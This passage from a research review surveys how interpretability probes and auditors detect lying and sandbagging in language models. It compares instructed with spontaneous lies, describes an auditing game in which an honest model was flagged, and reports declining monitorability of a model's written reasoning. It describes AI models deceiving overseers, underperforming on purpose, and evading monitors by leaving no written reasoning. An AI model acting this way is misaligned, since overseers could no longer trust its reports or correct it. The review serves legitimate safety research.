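Probes transferred well in other experiments. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies from one family of models could detect lies that a different family produced in a different way. A probe trained only on English lies had an average AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The language result is compatible with Kumar's, because translating a lie doesn't change what kind of lie it is. The transfer between families is less certain, because checks on whether answer length explained it gave mixed results.

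### Deception that nobody requested

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers had planted the deception or asked for it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) examines how much this matters for probes by comparing lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive.

Probes trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on honest and on deceptive answers) of 98.0% on instructed lies. The best result for probes trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones was 89.3%, compared with 93.4% for probes trained on spontaneous lies. When probes also had to tell whether the model had made something up or left something out, those trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with about 93% for those trained on spontaneous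 lies.

Instructed lies therefore seem a usable but imperfect substitute for spontaneous ones. Luikham tested only one model and used another to label the spontaneous lies. The labels matched a person's 82–85% of the time in a check of 120 answers.

A planted behaviour can be easier or harder for an auditor to detect than one that arises without being planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than gradual development does. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so the auditor loses evidence that might expose a model sandbagging for its own reasons.

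The auditors in these studies also knew there was probably something to find. Outside a game, an auditor may examine hundreds of honest models for each deceptive one, and a suspicious auditor may wrongly flag some of the honest ones. Yew, one of the harmless models in the sandbagging game, was a copy of the blue team's own comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious and gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging.

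The success rates will soon be out of date. The oversight games used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the sandbaggers and the main AuditBench models were versions of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024. Newer models could be better at either deceiving or auditing, and the fitted curves can't show whether overseers would keep the advantage they had in three of the four games.

Auditors may also get less evidence from newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning its GPT-6 Astra model writes out before answering had become harder to monitor. In the model card, as quoted by The Stack, OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".
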